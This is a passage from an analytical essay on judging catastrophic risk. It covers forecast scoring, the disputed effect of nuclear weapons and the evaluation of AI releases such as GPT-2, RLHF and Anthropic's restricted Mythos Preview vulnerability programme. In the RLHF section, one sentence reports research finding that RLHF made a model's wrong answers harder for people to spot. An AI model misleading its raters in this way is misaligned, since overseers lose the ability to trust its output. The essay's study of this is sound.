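The main objection to all of this is that nobody can be scored on a catastrophe that never occurred. Fischhoff asked who could refute someone's estimate of the chance of thermonuclear war in the 1960s. History has disproved only an estimate of 100 percent. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) similarly describes a field in which feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

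Ordinary scoring rules are little help. The commonly used Brier score squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a lower score is better. After a period without a catastrophe, an expert who had put the risk at 0.1 percent scores 0.000001, and one who had put it at 2 percent scores 0.0004. The lower forecast scores better even if the true risk was 2 percent. No outcome is ever observed for the comparison world, so half of each expert's judgment would go unscored even after a catastrophe.

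One partial answer is to score experts' predictions about individual steps toward a catastrophe. The laboratory trial made this possible for one step of a biological attack. The 15 forecasters who best predicted its result gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the whole group. The difference is small, and success at predicting novices' laboratory work may not show who can judge terrorists' intentions.

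Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters. This gives them a reason to think hard about questions whose answers will never be known. But if both groups share a mistaken belief, the method rewards them for repeating it.

Evaluators can also check whether an expert's answers are consistent, as in the experiments on the Cuban missile crisis, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

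Some claims about the comparison world can later be tested. For example, an expert may argue that a release mattered because the nearest rival was three years behind. If the rival matches the capability five months later, without copying it or hurrying in response, the expert was wrong about the lead time, and the estimate that depended on it has to change.

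## Nuclear weapons: why the verdict is still disputed

Scholars have argued about the effects of nuclear weapons since 1945, with far more evidence than anyone has about AI, and they still disagree about whether the weapons made a catastrophe more or less likely. There has been no third world war and no nuclear attack in that time. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling, who called the absence of nuclear attacks the most spectacular event of the past half century.

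Nuclear weapons may have prevented another world war, but the absence of a nuclear attack since 1945 only means that the world has so far avoided their main harm. To reach an overall verdict, we need to know how likely a world war would have been without nuclear weapons and how likely a nuclear war has been with them.

### The case that the bomb kept the peace

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make war less likely because leaders start wars when they expect to gain from them. In 1914 many generals expected a short war, and in 1941 Japan hoped that early victories would discourage the United States from fighting on. Waltz thought no leader could expect to gain from attacking an enemy with nuclear weapons, because even a small chance that a few of them would reach the attacker's cities outweighs any territory the attacker could win. In 1983 he and Robert Art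 wrote that the probability of war between the United States and the Soviet Union was "practically nil", and they credited each side's military deployments and the fear of escalation to nuclear war.

Gaddis, the historian who named the long peace, gave nuclear deterrence a large role in it. He also credited the simplicity of a world with only two great powers and the spy satellites that let each see what the other was doing.

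The United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Berlin, Cuba and the Middle East without going to war. Soviet pilots fought Americans in the air over Korea, but Moscow hid this and Washington kept quiet about it, which suggests both governments badly wanted to avoid a wider war. India and Pakistan fought major wars in 1965 and 1971. Since their nuclear tests in 1998, they have had a limited war in 1999 and crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* credits deterrence with helping to keep these from becoming full-scale wars, but also says India used more force in each of the last three crises.

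### The case that it made little difference

John Mueller, who now rejects alarm about AI, rejected Waltz's argument during the Cold War. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he pointed out that anyone who says the bomb prevented a world war has to assume there would otherwise have been one. He gave several reasons to doubt this. The Second World War had killed about 50 million people, and everyone in power remembered it. The United States and the Soviet Union had both emerged dominant in their own regions, so neither had a grievance worth another world war. Soviet doctrine favoured revolution and subversion over invasion. Both sides also believed that a small clash could easily grow into something intolerable, with or without nuclear weapons.

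His most concrete evidence is American industry. During the war the United States sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks, 1,966 locomotives and 16 million pairs of boots, while also fighting Germany and Japan. Stalin judged countries by their production figures. If he had overrun Western Europe, he would have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, with large gains but no way to stop the United States from preparing a long war of attrition.

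Mueller also points to the Korean War. North Korea attacked the South in 1950 with at least Stalin's acquiescence, even though the United States had a vast lead in atomic weapons. American troops then fought for a country that the US government had treated as peripheral, and Mueller thinks this taught Soviet leaders not to try again elsewhere.

The memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Mueller replies that it did restrain Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States, and that countries that wanted to expand by conquest started the war. By the end of 1945, those countries had been defeated. In support, he cites Waltz himself, who wrote that the two superpowers had more reason to be satisfied than most earlier great powers.

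Mueller compares a nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth floor and another conventional world war to a jump from the fifth, and argues that anyone who finds life even slightly satisfying will avoid both. The political scientist Robert Jervis replied that the comparison leaves out the possibility of victory. The winners of the Second World War suffered terribly but survived as states and gained from winning, so a reckless leader could hope to win another conventional war, whereas both sides could expect destruction in a nuclear one.

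Mueller partly agrees, granting that an aggressive fanatic might take over a great power and that nuclear weapons would then probably make a major war less likely. He calls this "extra insurance against unlikely calamity" and gives it little weight. But catastrophic risk consists of unlikely calamities, so the concession matters a good deal. If nuclear weapons lowered the chance of a world war by even half a percentage point a year, the benefit would be very large.

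Pinker also doubts that the bomb explains the peace. He notes that countries without nuclear weapons have repeatedly challenged countries that had them, as Argentina did when it seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. By one common count, there were sixteen wars between a nuclear state and a non-nuclear one from 1945 to 2010. These wars show that the bomb does not deter every attack, but they are weaker evidence about whether it prevents world war, because Argentina never threatened Britain's survival and had little reason to expect a nuclear reply.

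### The case that luck played a part

*The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan's study of how the American military handled its nuclear weapons, describes an incident from the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound as an order to take off, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing war had begun. An officer stopped the aircraft by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

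Sagan argued that such failures are normal in complicated organisations, where safety devices can interact in unplanned ways and staff have reasons to hide mistakes. The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that some crises ended safely because of events nobody controlled, or because somebody broke the rules, and that people who credit deterrence for these outcomes become overconfident.

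Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous*, is sceptical of this kind of alarm. He points out that nobody has used the bomb since 1945, even though eight more countries have acquired it and the world has been through many crises. He thinks the Cuban missile crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war.

Sagan and Pelopidas could agree with Waltz on some points, since the bomb could have made deliberate war between great powers much rarer while creating a new danger of accidental war. The two effects may also depend on each other. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) reviews books by scholars who doubt that nuclear weapons ended intense rivalry between the states that have them, and finds that even in these books the fear of inadvertent escalation discourages war. If so, a government that removed every chance of losing control would also remove some of the reason for caution.

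### The figure of 2.7 million

Political scientists have also tried to settle the question with statistics. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) compared pairs of countries, treating each pair in each year as one observation. He found that the odds of war were much lower when both countries had nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars were more likely when only one did. Pairs with two nuclear powers also seemed to take more risks in smaller disputes. Scholars call this combination the stability–instability paradox, in which both sides may feel freer to fight a limited war because neither expects the other to start a nuclear one.

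By an earlier estimate, pairs of nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller repeated the analysis in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation...* (2013) and concluded that a computational error had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million.

An estimate that large usually means that one of the groups contains no events. Models of this kind, called logistic regressions, find the effect that best fits the data. If nuclear-armed pairs fought no wars, a hundredfold reduction fits better than a tenfold one, and a millionfold reduction fits better still. No finite number fits best, so the software stops at a huge value that depends on its settings. It may also report a small margin of error, which makes the result look precise.

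A rough calculation shows how little the data can support. *No paradox here* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) counts 44 pairs of nuclear-armed countries between 1954 and 2010, for a total of 1,115 pair-years. Suppose that ordinary pairs go to war once in 5,000 pair-years, an invented but reasonable figure. If nuclear weapons had no effect, the expected number of wars between the nuclear pairs would be about 0.2, and the chance of seeing none would be 80 percent. Reducing the ordinary rate by a factor of 2.7 million would mean one war in 13.5 billion pair-years.

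When a group has no events, statisticians often add half an event to it. Half a war in 1,115 pair-years is a rate of about one in 2,200, which would make the nuclear pairs look more than twice as likely to go to war as ordinary ones. The correction alone changes the result from an enormous reduction to an increase.

In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Bell and Miller used more suitable methods and accounted for earlier conflict between the countries. They found that pairs of nuclear-armed countries were not significantly less likely to go to war, nor significantly more or less aggressive in conflicts short of war. Pairs with one nuclear-armed country had more low-level conflict but not more wars, apparently because countries widen their interests after they get nuclear weapons. These results don't show that nuclear weapons fail to prevent war, because with so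 few cases the analysis could miss even a large effect.

There are fewer than 44 useful cases. The data contain no military conflict for 25 of the pairs, such as Britain and France. The five pairs with the most conflict account for only 193 pair-years, and three of them involve the United States. If hostile pairs like these would each go to war once every 50 years on average without nuclear weapons, they should have fought about four wars in that time. The chance of no wars would be about 2 percent, so seeing none would be fairly strong evidence for deterrence. The chance of at most one would be about 10 percent, so seeing one would be much weaker evidence.

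How a single conflict is classified can change the conclusion. In the Kargil War of 1999, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir and India drove them out. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which keeps a widely used record of wars, puts the deaths at over 1,000, the usual threshold for a war. If the estimate were somewhat lower, the conflict would not count as a war.

Other studies disagree about smaller conflicts. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden* (2023) reanalyses Bell and Miller's data and finds that their evidence that nuclear states become more aggressive depends on including every pair of countries and treating them as comparable. Under other assumptions, that effect becomes unreliable and a deterrent effect appears, in which opponents start fewer disputes with nuclear-armed states. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) examines international crises from 1945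 to 2000 and finds that opponents of nuclear states used violence with more restraint, but that the weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

Bailo and Goldsmith object to comparing India and Pakistan with pairs such as Tanzania and Turkey, which would have little reason to fight anyway. They used a method called synthetic control, which meant building, for each rivalry, a weighted mixture of other pairs whose history of conflict had been similar before both rivals had the bomb. They then treated the gap in conflict between the real pair and the mixture in later years as the effect of nuclear weapons.

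After 1990, when Pakistan became a nuclear state according to the study, India and Pakistan had more conflict than the mixture of other countries they were compared with. China and India did not after 1988, and neither did North Korea and the United States after 2006, so only one of the three cases fits the stability–instability paradox. The North Korean result rests on just a few years of data, and no mixture of other countries can fully reproduce the dispute over Kashmir. Even so, this comparison is much closer to the right question than comparing nuclear powers with the whole world.

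### Wars through other countries

Most of these studies count only direct fighting. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) argue that this is why the results are so mixed. They added a measure of indirect conflict and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in it. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, a podcast page based on the study, gives proxy warfare, military assistance, covert action and cyber operations as examples.

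The finding could mean that the bomb pushed great powers to fight through other countries, but the superpowers might have done so anyway. Mueller had already written that the Soviet Union preferred subversion and guerrilla war, and that nuclear weapons mattered little at that level of conflict. Comparing countries with and without the bomb cannot easily separate these explanations, because countries that build nuclear weapons tend to have distant interests and dangerous rivals.

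If the bomb did divert wars in this way, any assessment of its effects should include the people killed in them. The wars in Korea and Vietnam each killed more than a million people. Someone who counts only direct wars between nuclear powers would include the benefit of avoiding a war in Germany but omit the deaths in Vietnam.

### Two close calls

On 27 October 1962, two days after the alarm at Volk Field, American ships near Cuba dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow, its batteries were low and the heat inside was extreme. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, concluded that war might have started and ordered the torpedo made ready. Vasili Arkhipov, an officer of equal rank on board, helped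 calm him, and B-59 surfaced.

Other Soviet submariners have doubted Orlov's story. Arkhipov gave a different account in 1997, in which the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it and the captain could easily have thought he was under attack.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were very bad because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, reported the alert as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Investigators later found that the system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

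*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report that Pelopidas co-wrote for the British research institute Chatham House, counts both incidents among thirteen cases in which governments or their forces came close to using nuclear weapons. It concludes that individual judgment, sometimes in breach of procedure, prevented disaster more than once. On this view, another officer in Petrov's place might have passed on the warning, and Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide.

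In a 2017 article, *"On the Brink"—Really?*, the French strategic analyst Bruno Tertrais examined a longer list of episodes and concluded that human prudence and well-designed controls explain the absence of nuclear war better than luck does. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His superiors could check the satellites' warning against ground radar, and they would have had to persuade the country's leaders before any launch. On this view, Arkhipov was also part of the system of controls, because navies put several senior officers on a vessel partly so that they can restrain one another.

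The two sides can agree on everything that happened that night and still reach very different estimates of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both think another duty officer would have passed on the alarm half the time. One side thinks there was a 20 percent chance that the leaders would then have believed the alarm before the radar contradicted it, and a 20 percent chance that they would have launched if they believed it. The chance of nuclear war is then 2 percent. The other side puts those two chances at 1 percent and 10 percent, which makes the chance of war 0.05 percent, or one-fortieth as high.

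### What the archives can settle

Documents can disprove many claims about the effects of nuclear weapons. Harry Truman believed that his nuclear threat had driven Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, and Dwight Eisenhower believed that another had brought China to serious talks over Korea in 1953. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, reexamined both episodes and, according to Mueller, found that neither threat had been communicated very well and that other events, including Stalin's death, mattered more.

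Archives can also show what armies were prepared to do. A Czechoslovak war plan from 1964, which historians found after the Cold War, called for the country's troops to reach Lyon on the ninth day of a nuclear war. The plan assumed that NATO would attack first, so it is good evidence of how the Warsaw Pact expected to fight but poor evidence that its leaders wanted to start a war or that only nuclear weapons held them back.

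Motives are harder to document than decisions. During the Kargil War, the Indian cabinet ordered its forces not to cross the line dividing Kashmir. India's army chief at the time later said this was mainly to win international support. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly, quoted by Bailo and Goldsmith, rejects that explanation and argues that India was afraid of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. He infers this and acknowledges that he has no incontrovertible public statement to support it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Conditional restraint* argues that Kargil was not a case of nuclear deterrence. Scholars also disagree about Pakistan's motives. *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, an article in War on the Rocks, disputes the common view that Pakistan's new weapons encouraged the attack.

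Minutes of the Indian cabinet's discussions might narrow this dispute, though ministers can have several reasons for a decision and record only those that seem respectable. No document can show what a person would have done in a situation that never arose. With a complete log from B-59, historians could establish whether Savitsky gave the order and whether the crew loaded the torpedo, but not whether he would have fired it if Arkhipov had been on another vessel. They cannot test a frightened captain's decision in a laboratory, as atmospheric scientists could test how chlorine destroys ozone.

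Secrecy also limits how many close calls researchers can count. The United States reviews many secret documents for release after 25 years, but most other nuclear states disclose much less. Sagan found his cases only after difficult archival work and thought there were probably many more. Finding more would not necessarily support the pessimists, because each case could also show how a safeguard had worked.

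Historians and statisticians have argued about whose methods better suit such questions. Gavin recommends documents. In Good Authority, a political science site, two researchers who study nuclear threats reply that statistics can reveal broad patterns that a few famous cases would hide. They have a good argument about threats, because there have been many, but there have been almost no wars between nuclear powers in which to look for a pattern.

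### How assumptions decide the sign

Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be a 1 percent chance each year of a conventional world war that kills 60 million people, or 0.6 million expected deaths a year. Suppose also that nuclear weapons prevent every such war, but that a nuclear war would kill 500 million. If the chance of a nuclear war is 0.2 percent a year, the expected toll is 1 million deaths a year, and the weapons do more harm than good. At 0.1 percent, the expected toll is 0.5 million, and they do more good than harm. All these figures are illustrative.

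The two sides balance if the risk of nuclear war is 0.12 percent a year. No one can tell from the historical record whether the actual risk has been higher or lower, since 81 years without a nuclear war are only about 8 percent more probable at a risk of 0.1 percent a year than at 0.2 percent.

Close calls do not settle the dispute either. If the thirteen cases in the Chatham House report are a complete list, and each had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a full nuclear war, the risk has averaged 0.16 percent a year since 1945, which is above the line. If each chance was 1 in 1,000, the risk is 0.016 percent, far below it. The lower figure is not absurd even if Orlov's account is true, because a nuclear torpedo fired at one American ship would not necessarily have led to a war that killed 500 million people.

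The verdict can also depend on how harm is measured. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that one nuclear war in ten would destroy civilisation and that a conventional war never would.

| Yearly measure | No nuclear weapons | Nuclear war at 0.2% | Nuclear war at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.6 million | 1 million | 0.5 million |
| Chance of a war that kills at least a million | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
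| Chance that civilisation collapses | 0 | 0.02% | 0.01% |

*Illustrative figures, assuming that nuclear weapons prevent all conventional world wars.*

At a rate of 0.2 percent, nuclear weapons make a war that kills at least a million people one-fifth as likely, but they raise the expected number of deaths by two thirds. Someone who cares only about the collapse of civilisation will count them as harmful at either rate.

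Defenders of nuclear weapons can challenge the zero in the last row. People in a world without the bomb would still know how to build one, and countries in a conventional world war would hurry to do so. If one such war in five turned nuclear, and one in ten of those ended civilisation, the yearly chance of collapse would be 0.02 percent, the same as in the more dangerous of the two armed worlds. The figure might be lower, since hastily built arsenals would be small. The objection does not apply if the comparison is with a world where nobody ever discovered how to make the weapons.

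The opposite assumption, that nuclear weapons prevent every conventional world war, favors nuclear weapons. If they prevent only half of these wars, they save 0.3 million lives a year, and the balance point falls to 0.06 percent. It falls much further if Mueller is right that such a war was very unlikely even without them. If they also caused 100,000 extra deaths a year in proxy wars, the original balance point would fall from 0.12 to 0.10 percent.

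The verdict can also reverse if the dangers change over time. Suppose the yearly chance of a conventional world war without the bomb was 1 percent for the first forty years and 0.1 percent after that, while the chance of nuclear war stayed at 0.1 percent throughout. After forty years, the weapons have prevented 24 million expected deaths and caused 20 million. From then on, they cause 0.44 million more expected deaths each year than they prevent, so the net gain is gone by about the fiftieth year. A historian writing in 1985 and one writing in 2026 could accept all these figures and reach opposite verdicts.

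### Why the disagreement lasts

More evidence would do most to resolve the disagreements caused by secrecy. Russian, Chinese, Pakistani and Israeli records could reveal close calls unknown outside those governments and show how their safeguards performed. Estimates of the risk would still vary widely, because people interpret even well-documented incidents differently.

The shortage of cases is harder to overcome. Researchers can also study crises, threats and indirect conflicts, which are much more common than wars between nuclear powers. *Nuclear Opportunism*, for instance, uses the conflicts of 2025 to argue that nuclear weapons now encourage governments to use limited conventional force. But a finding about limited force may not apply to world war, and only more wars between nuclear powers would provide direct evidence.

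The choice of baseline depends partly on facts. Soviet records might show whether Stalin ever seriously considered attacking Western Europe and what held him back, which would make some accounts of a world without the bomb more believable than others. But no record can show which baseline is the right one, and people who argue about "the effect of the bomb" often have different baselines in mind.

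Evidence is even less useful for choosing a measure of harm. Climate research could improve estimates of how many people would starve after a nuclear war, and so of whether civilisation would survive. But people would still have to decide how to weigh a small chance of collapse against a larger chance of another world war. They would also have to choose a time horizon, since someone concerned with the next ten years can reasonably ignore a small yearly risk that would worry someone who cares about the next five hundred.

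Many of the participants also have a stake in the answer. Governments with nuclear weapons need to justify spending large sums on them, while disarmament campaigners need the public to believe that the danger is serious. Kjølv Egeland and Pelopidas reported in 2022 that research institutes working on nuclear policy commonly take money from arms manufacturers or from governments that rely on the weapons. Scholars have reputations tied to positions they took decades ago. New documents may change few of these people's minds, because each side can interpret them in its own favour. It would help if both sides wrote down, before an archive opened, what they expected to find and which findings would count against them.

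## Judging AI releases so far: GPT-2, human-feedback training and Claude Mythos

The record for judging past AI releases is much shorter than the one for nuclear weapons. In 2019, GPT-2 became one of the first models that a developer held back for fear of misuse.

### GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to write fake news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

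That is only weak evidence that the fears were mistaken. People who post fake reviews do not name the model that wrote them, so OpenAI could have missed much misuse. But none of the harms it feared came close to a million deaths, so the staged release can hardly have changed catastrophic risk directly. It also gained little time, because Vanya Cohen and a colleague published their copy of the full model in August 2019, about six months after the announcement and more than two months before OpenAI published its own.

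Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community to study GPT-2's staged release and the experiments that followed it. AI researchers normally expect one another to publish their software promptly. Shevlane found that people who tried to change this norm because of the risks had minor successes, but made slow progress and met resistance. A staged release also depends on other people holding back, and those who reproduced GPT-2 included an undergraduate.

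Compared with immediate publication, GPT-2's staged release can fairly be called overcautious if only what people then did with the model counts, and a useful precedent if what developers learned counts too. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through its own servers, where it could watch for misuse. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, so the experience may have influenced how Anthropic released Mythos Preview seven years later. But companies also have commercial reasons to keep strong models on their own servers and might have done so anyway. Internal documents could show whether the people who planned the later releases had GPT-2 in mind.

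### Training on human feedback

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, helped later models follow instructions. In RLHF, people choose the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, published an influential version of the method in 2017 with colleagues there and at DeepMind.

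In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used RLHF and set off a commercial race. Critics asked whether a safety technique had made AI more dangerous by making it easier to sell. In his January 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano replied that his early work on the technique had done more good than harm.

Christiano thought RLHF had added little to the companies' profits, because a model that merely imitates good human answers works nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. He saw RLHF as roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano answered that the chat format and easy access mattered more, and that the public had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3.

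Experiments OpenAI published earlier in 2022 give each of them some support. Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But models trained only to imitate human-written answers also beat the original GPT-3, by a smaller margin. If Christiano is right that imitation was nearly good enough, RLHF also did little to make the chatbots of 2022 better behaved, and the case for it must depend on its value for research.

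Christiano also argued that, as models improved, somebody was increasingly certain to use human feedback anyway. Anthropic and DeepMind both described RLHF chatbots in 2022, but this is limited evidence for his claim because neither company invented the method independently. DeepMind staff had helped write the 2017 paper, and two of its other authors had co-founded Anthropic.

Even if RLHF brought the boom forward, Christiano doubted that this was very harmful. Had the boom come later, he thought, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly. His critics think an extra year before the boom would have given people time for safety research and legislation while fewer companies were racing. Settling this would require knowing when truly dangerous systems will arrive and how much useful work people would have done in the extra time.

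The benefit to safety is also in dispute. Christiano wanted RLHF mainly as a foundation for more ambitious methods, such as using AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems, and researchers could not test those methods until the basic one worked. Critics object that RLHF rewards answers that look good to the raters, so a model can learn to hide its mistakes. Wen and colleagues later found some evidence for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), where the training made a model's wrong answers harder for people to spot without making the model better at the tasks. Christiano himself expected people to find it hard to evaluate what AI systems do, and he warned against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment.

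RLHF probably changed catastrophic risk little in either direction if companies would otherwise have used imitation. If the chatbot boom would otherwise have come two years later, RLHF's effect depends mostly on what people would have done with those two years, and neither side has evidence about that.

### The alternatives to Project Glasswing

The records are much better for Claude Mythos Preview. The decision to judge is Anthropic's choice on 7 April 2026 to give the model only to selected defenders. The capability is finding software flaws and building working exploits for them without human help. The harm considered here is a cyberattack that kills at least a million people within five years of that decision.

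Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the restriction. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to repair critical software first. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations, with up to $100 million in free use.

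Anthropic changed these terms between April and October, so a verdict on the original terms may not hold for the later ones. In June it added about 150 organisations. In August, according to TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), it let business customers scan their code with the newer Mythos 5. Customers received findings and suggested repairs but could not prompt the model themselves. In October Anthropic opened a programme that vetted security teams can apply to.

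At least three comparison worlds are worth considering:

- **Open release.** Anthropic gives everyone Mythos Preview in April 2026, without safeguards that could reliably stop misuse. By its own account, no company had such safeguards then.
- **No model.** No company builds a model this capable during the five years. This tests the effect of the capability itself, since Anthropic could not have brought such a world about.
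- **A rival's release.** Anthropic shelves the model, and a rival later reaches the same level and releases an equivalent without giving defenders a head start.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability into one index. The group's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. If the trend had continued without it, another model would have reached the same level around November 2026. The full interval gives a range from July 2026 to May 2027.

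OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another model from that spring, was about three months ahead of the trend. Sceptics had pointed out that it matched Mythos Preview on many tests and that no disaster had followed its launch. Epoch AI says the two models appeared tied because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, much weaker than the one defenders received, and because several tests were too easy to distinguish the two models.

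Mythos Preview had a clear lead only in building exploits. A defender mainly needs to find flaws, and earlier models were already good at that. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software by February. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview improved on earlier models at finding flaws mostly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. It can often check that a flaw is real by exploiting it, which saves human reviewers' time.

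In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models with closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that open models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

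GLM-5.3 followed in August, four to five months after Project Glasswing began. Fasano and colleagues treat it as the arrival of the models comparable to Mythos Preview that Anthropic had warned about, but Epoch AI's index suggests it was less capable. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3 scored level with the best closed models of six to seven months before its launch, which was January or February, before Mythos Preview.

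So GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of thing, though probably not as well, and attackers may not need it to do as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment with Firefox, whose developers publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to build exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. The exploits worked after a single click by the victim. Defenders therefore had a head start of four to five months over attackers with a useful free tool, and a longer one over attackers with a free equivalent of Mythos Preview.

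### What the counts of flaws measure

Whether the head start lowered the risk depends on what defenders repaired. The published counts seem contradictory because they cover different things.

| Count | Date in 2026 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 129,000 | April to July | Verified flaws of any severity, from a survey of some Glasswing partners |
| 37,966 | 2 November | Possible flaws that Claude models found in open-source software, before any checking |
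| 6,009 | 2 November | Flaws that outside firms confirmed, out of 6,376 they reviewed |
| 5,087 | 2 November | Reports sent to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software |
| 629 | 2 November | Reported flaws for which maintainers have since released a repair |
| 217 | 2 November | Entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger |
| 442 | 9 November | Entries in the public catalogue of software flaws (CVEs) that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic |
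| 2 | 9 November | Flaws among those 442 that attackers have exploited, as far as VulnCheck knows |

The largest number is also the hardest to check, because most of the flaws are in the partners' own products, where outsiders cannot see them. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that partners found the 129,000 flaws and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source code added 5,500. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated high or critical. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes the company's view that the true impact is "at least five times higher", because only some partners answered the survey. That would follow if the partners who did not answer had found about as much as those who did, but partners with impressive results had more reason to answer.

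The open-source figures come from a dashboard maintained by Anthropic (2026). Anthropic is reporting on its own project, but it publishes enough detail for others to recalculate the results. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has recalculated them several times. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 repairs for 37,966 findings, a rate of 0.6 percent, and calls it a staggering failure.

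KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by a small German technology site, explains the difference between 217 and 629. The smaller number includes only ledger entries marked "fixed", while the larger includes every reported flaw for which a repair has appeared, whether or not the maintainer answered the report. It also makes more sense to calculate the repair rate from the flaws reported to maintainers, because nobody can repair a flaw that is still on Anthropic's list of unchecked candidates. Maintainers have repaired 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12 percent.

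The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck found only 15 new repairs between September and November, while the dashboard's total rose by 208 from the 421 that Garrity (2026) noted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The earliest figures, relayed by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, show that maintainers had repaired 97 of 1,596 reported flaws by 22 May, about 6 percent. The repaired share has since risen, but the number of reported flaws still awaiting repair has grown from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

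VulnCheck also misreads the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic withholds them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own. Garrity's September analysis supports his point better, because it lists 18 flaws that somebody had repaired before Anthropic reported them. Attackers can presumably rediscover flaws too.

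His doubts about quality are more convincing. Anthropic's dashboard shows that reviewers confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they checked, but they had checked only 17 percent of all findings. They also counted a real flaw as confirmed even if the software's maintainer did not think it worth fixing. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Of 34 published reports on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, curl's maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine.

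Checking such reports takes time that maintainers could spend on dangerous flaws. In October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because of what its maintainers called an avalanche of reports from all sources.

### Why few recorded repairs do not show failure

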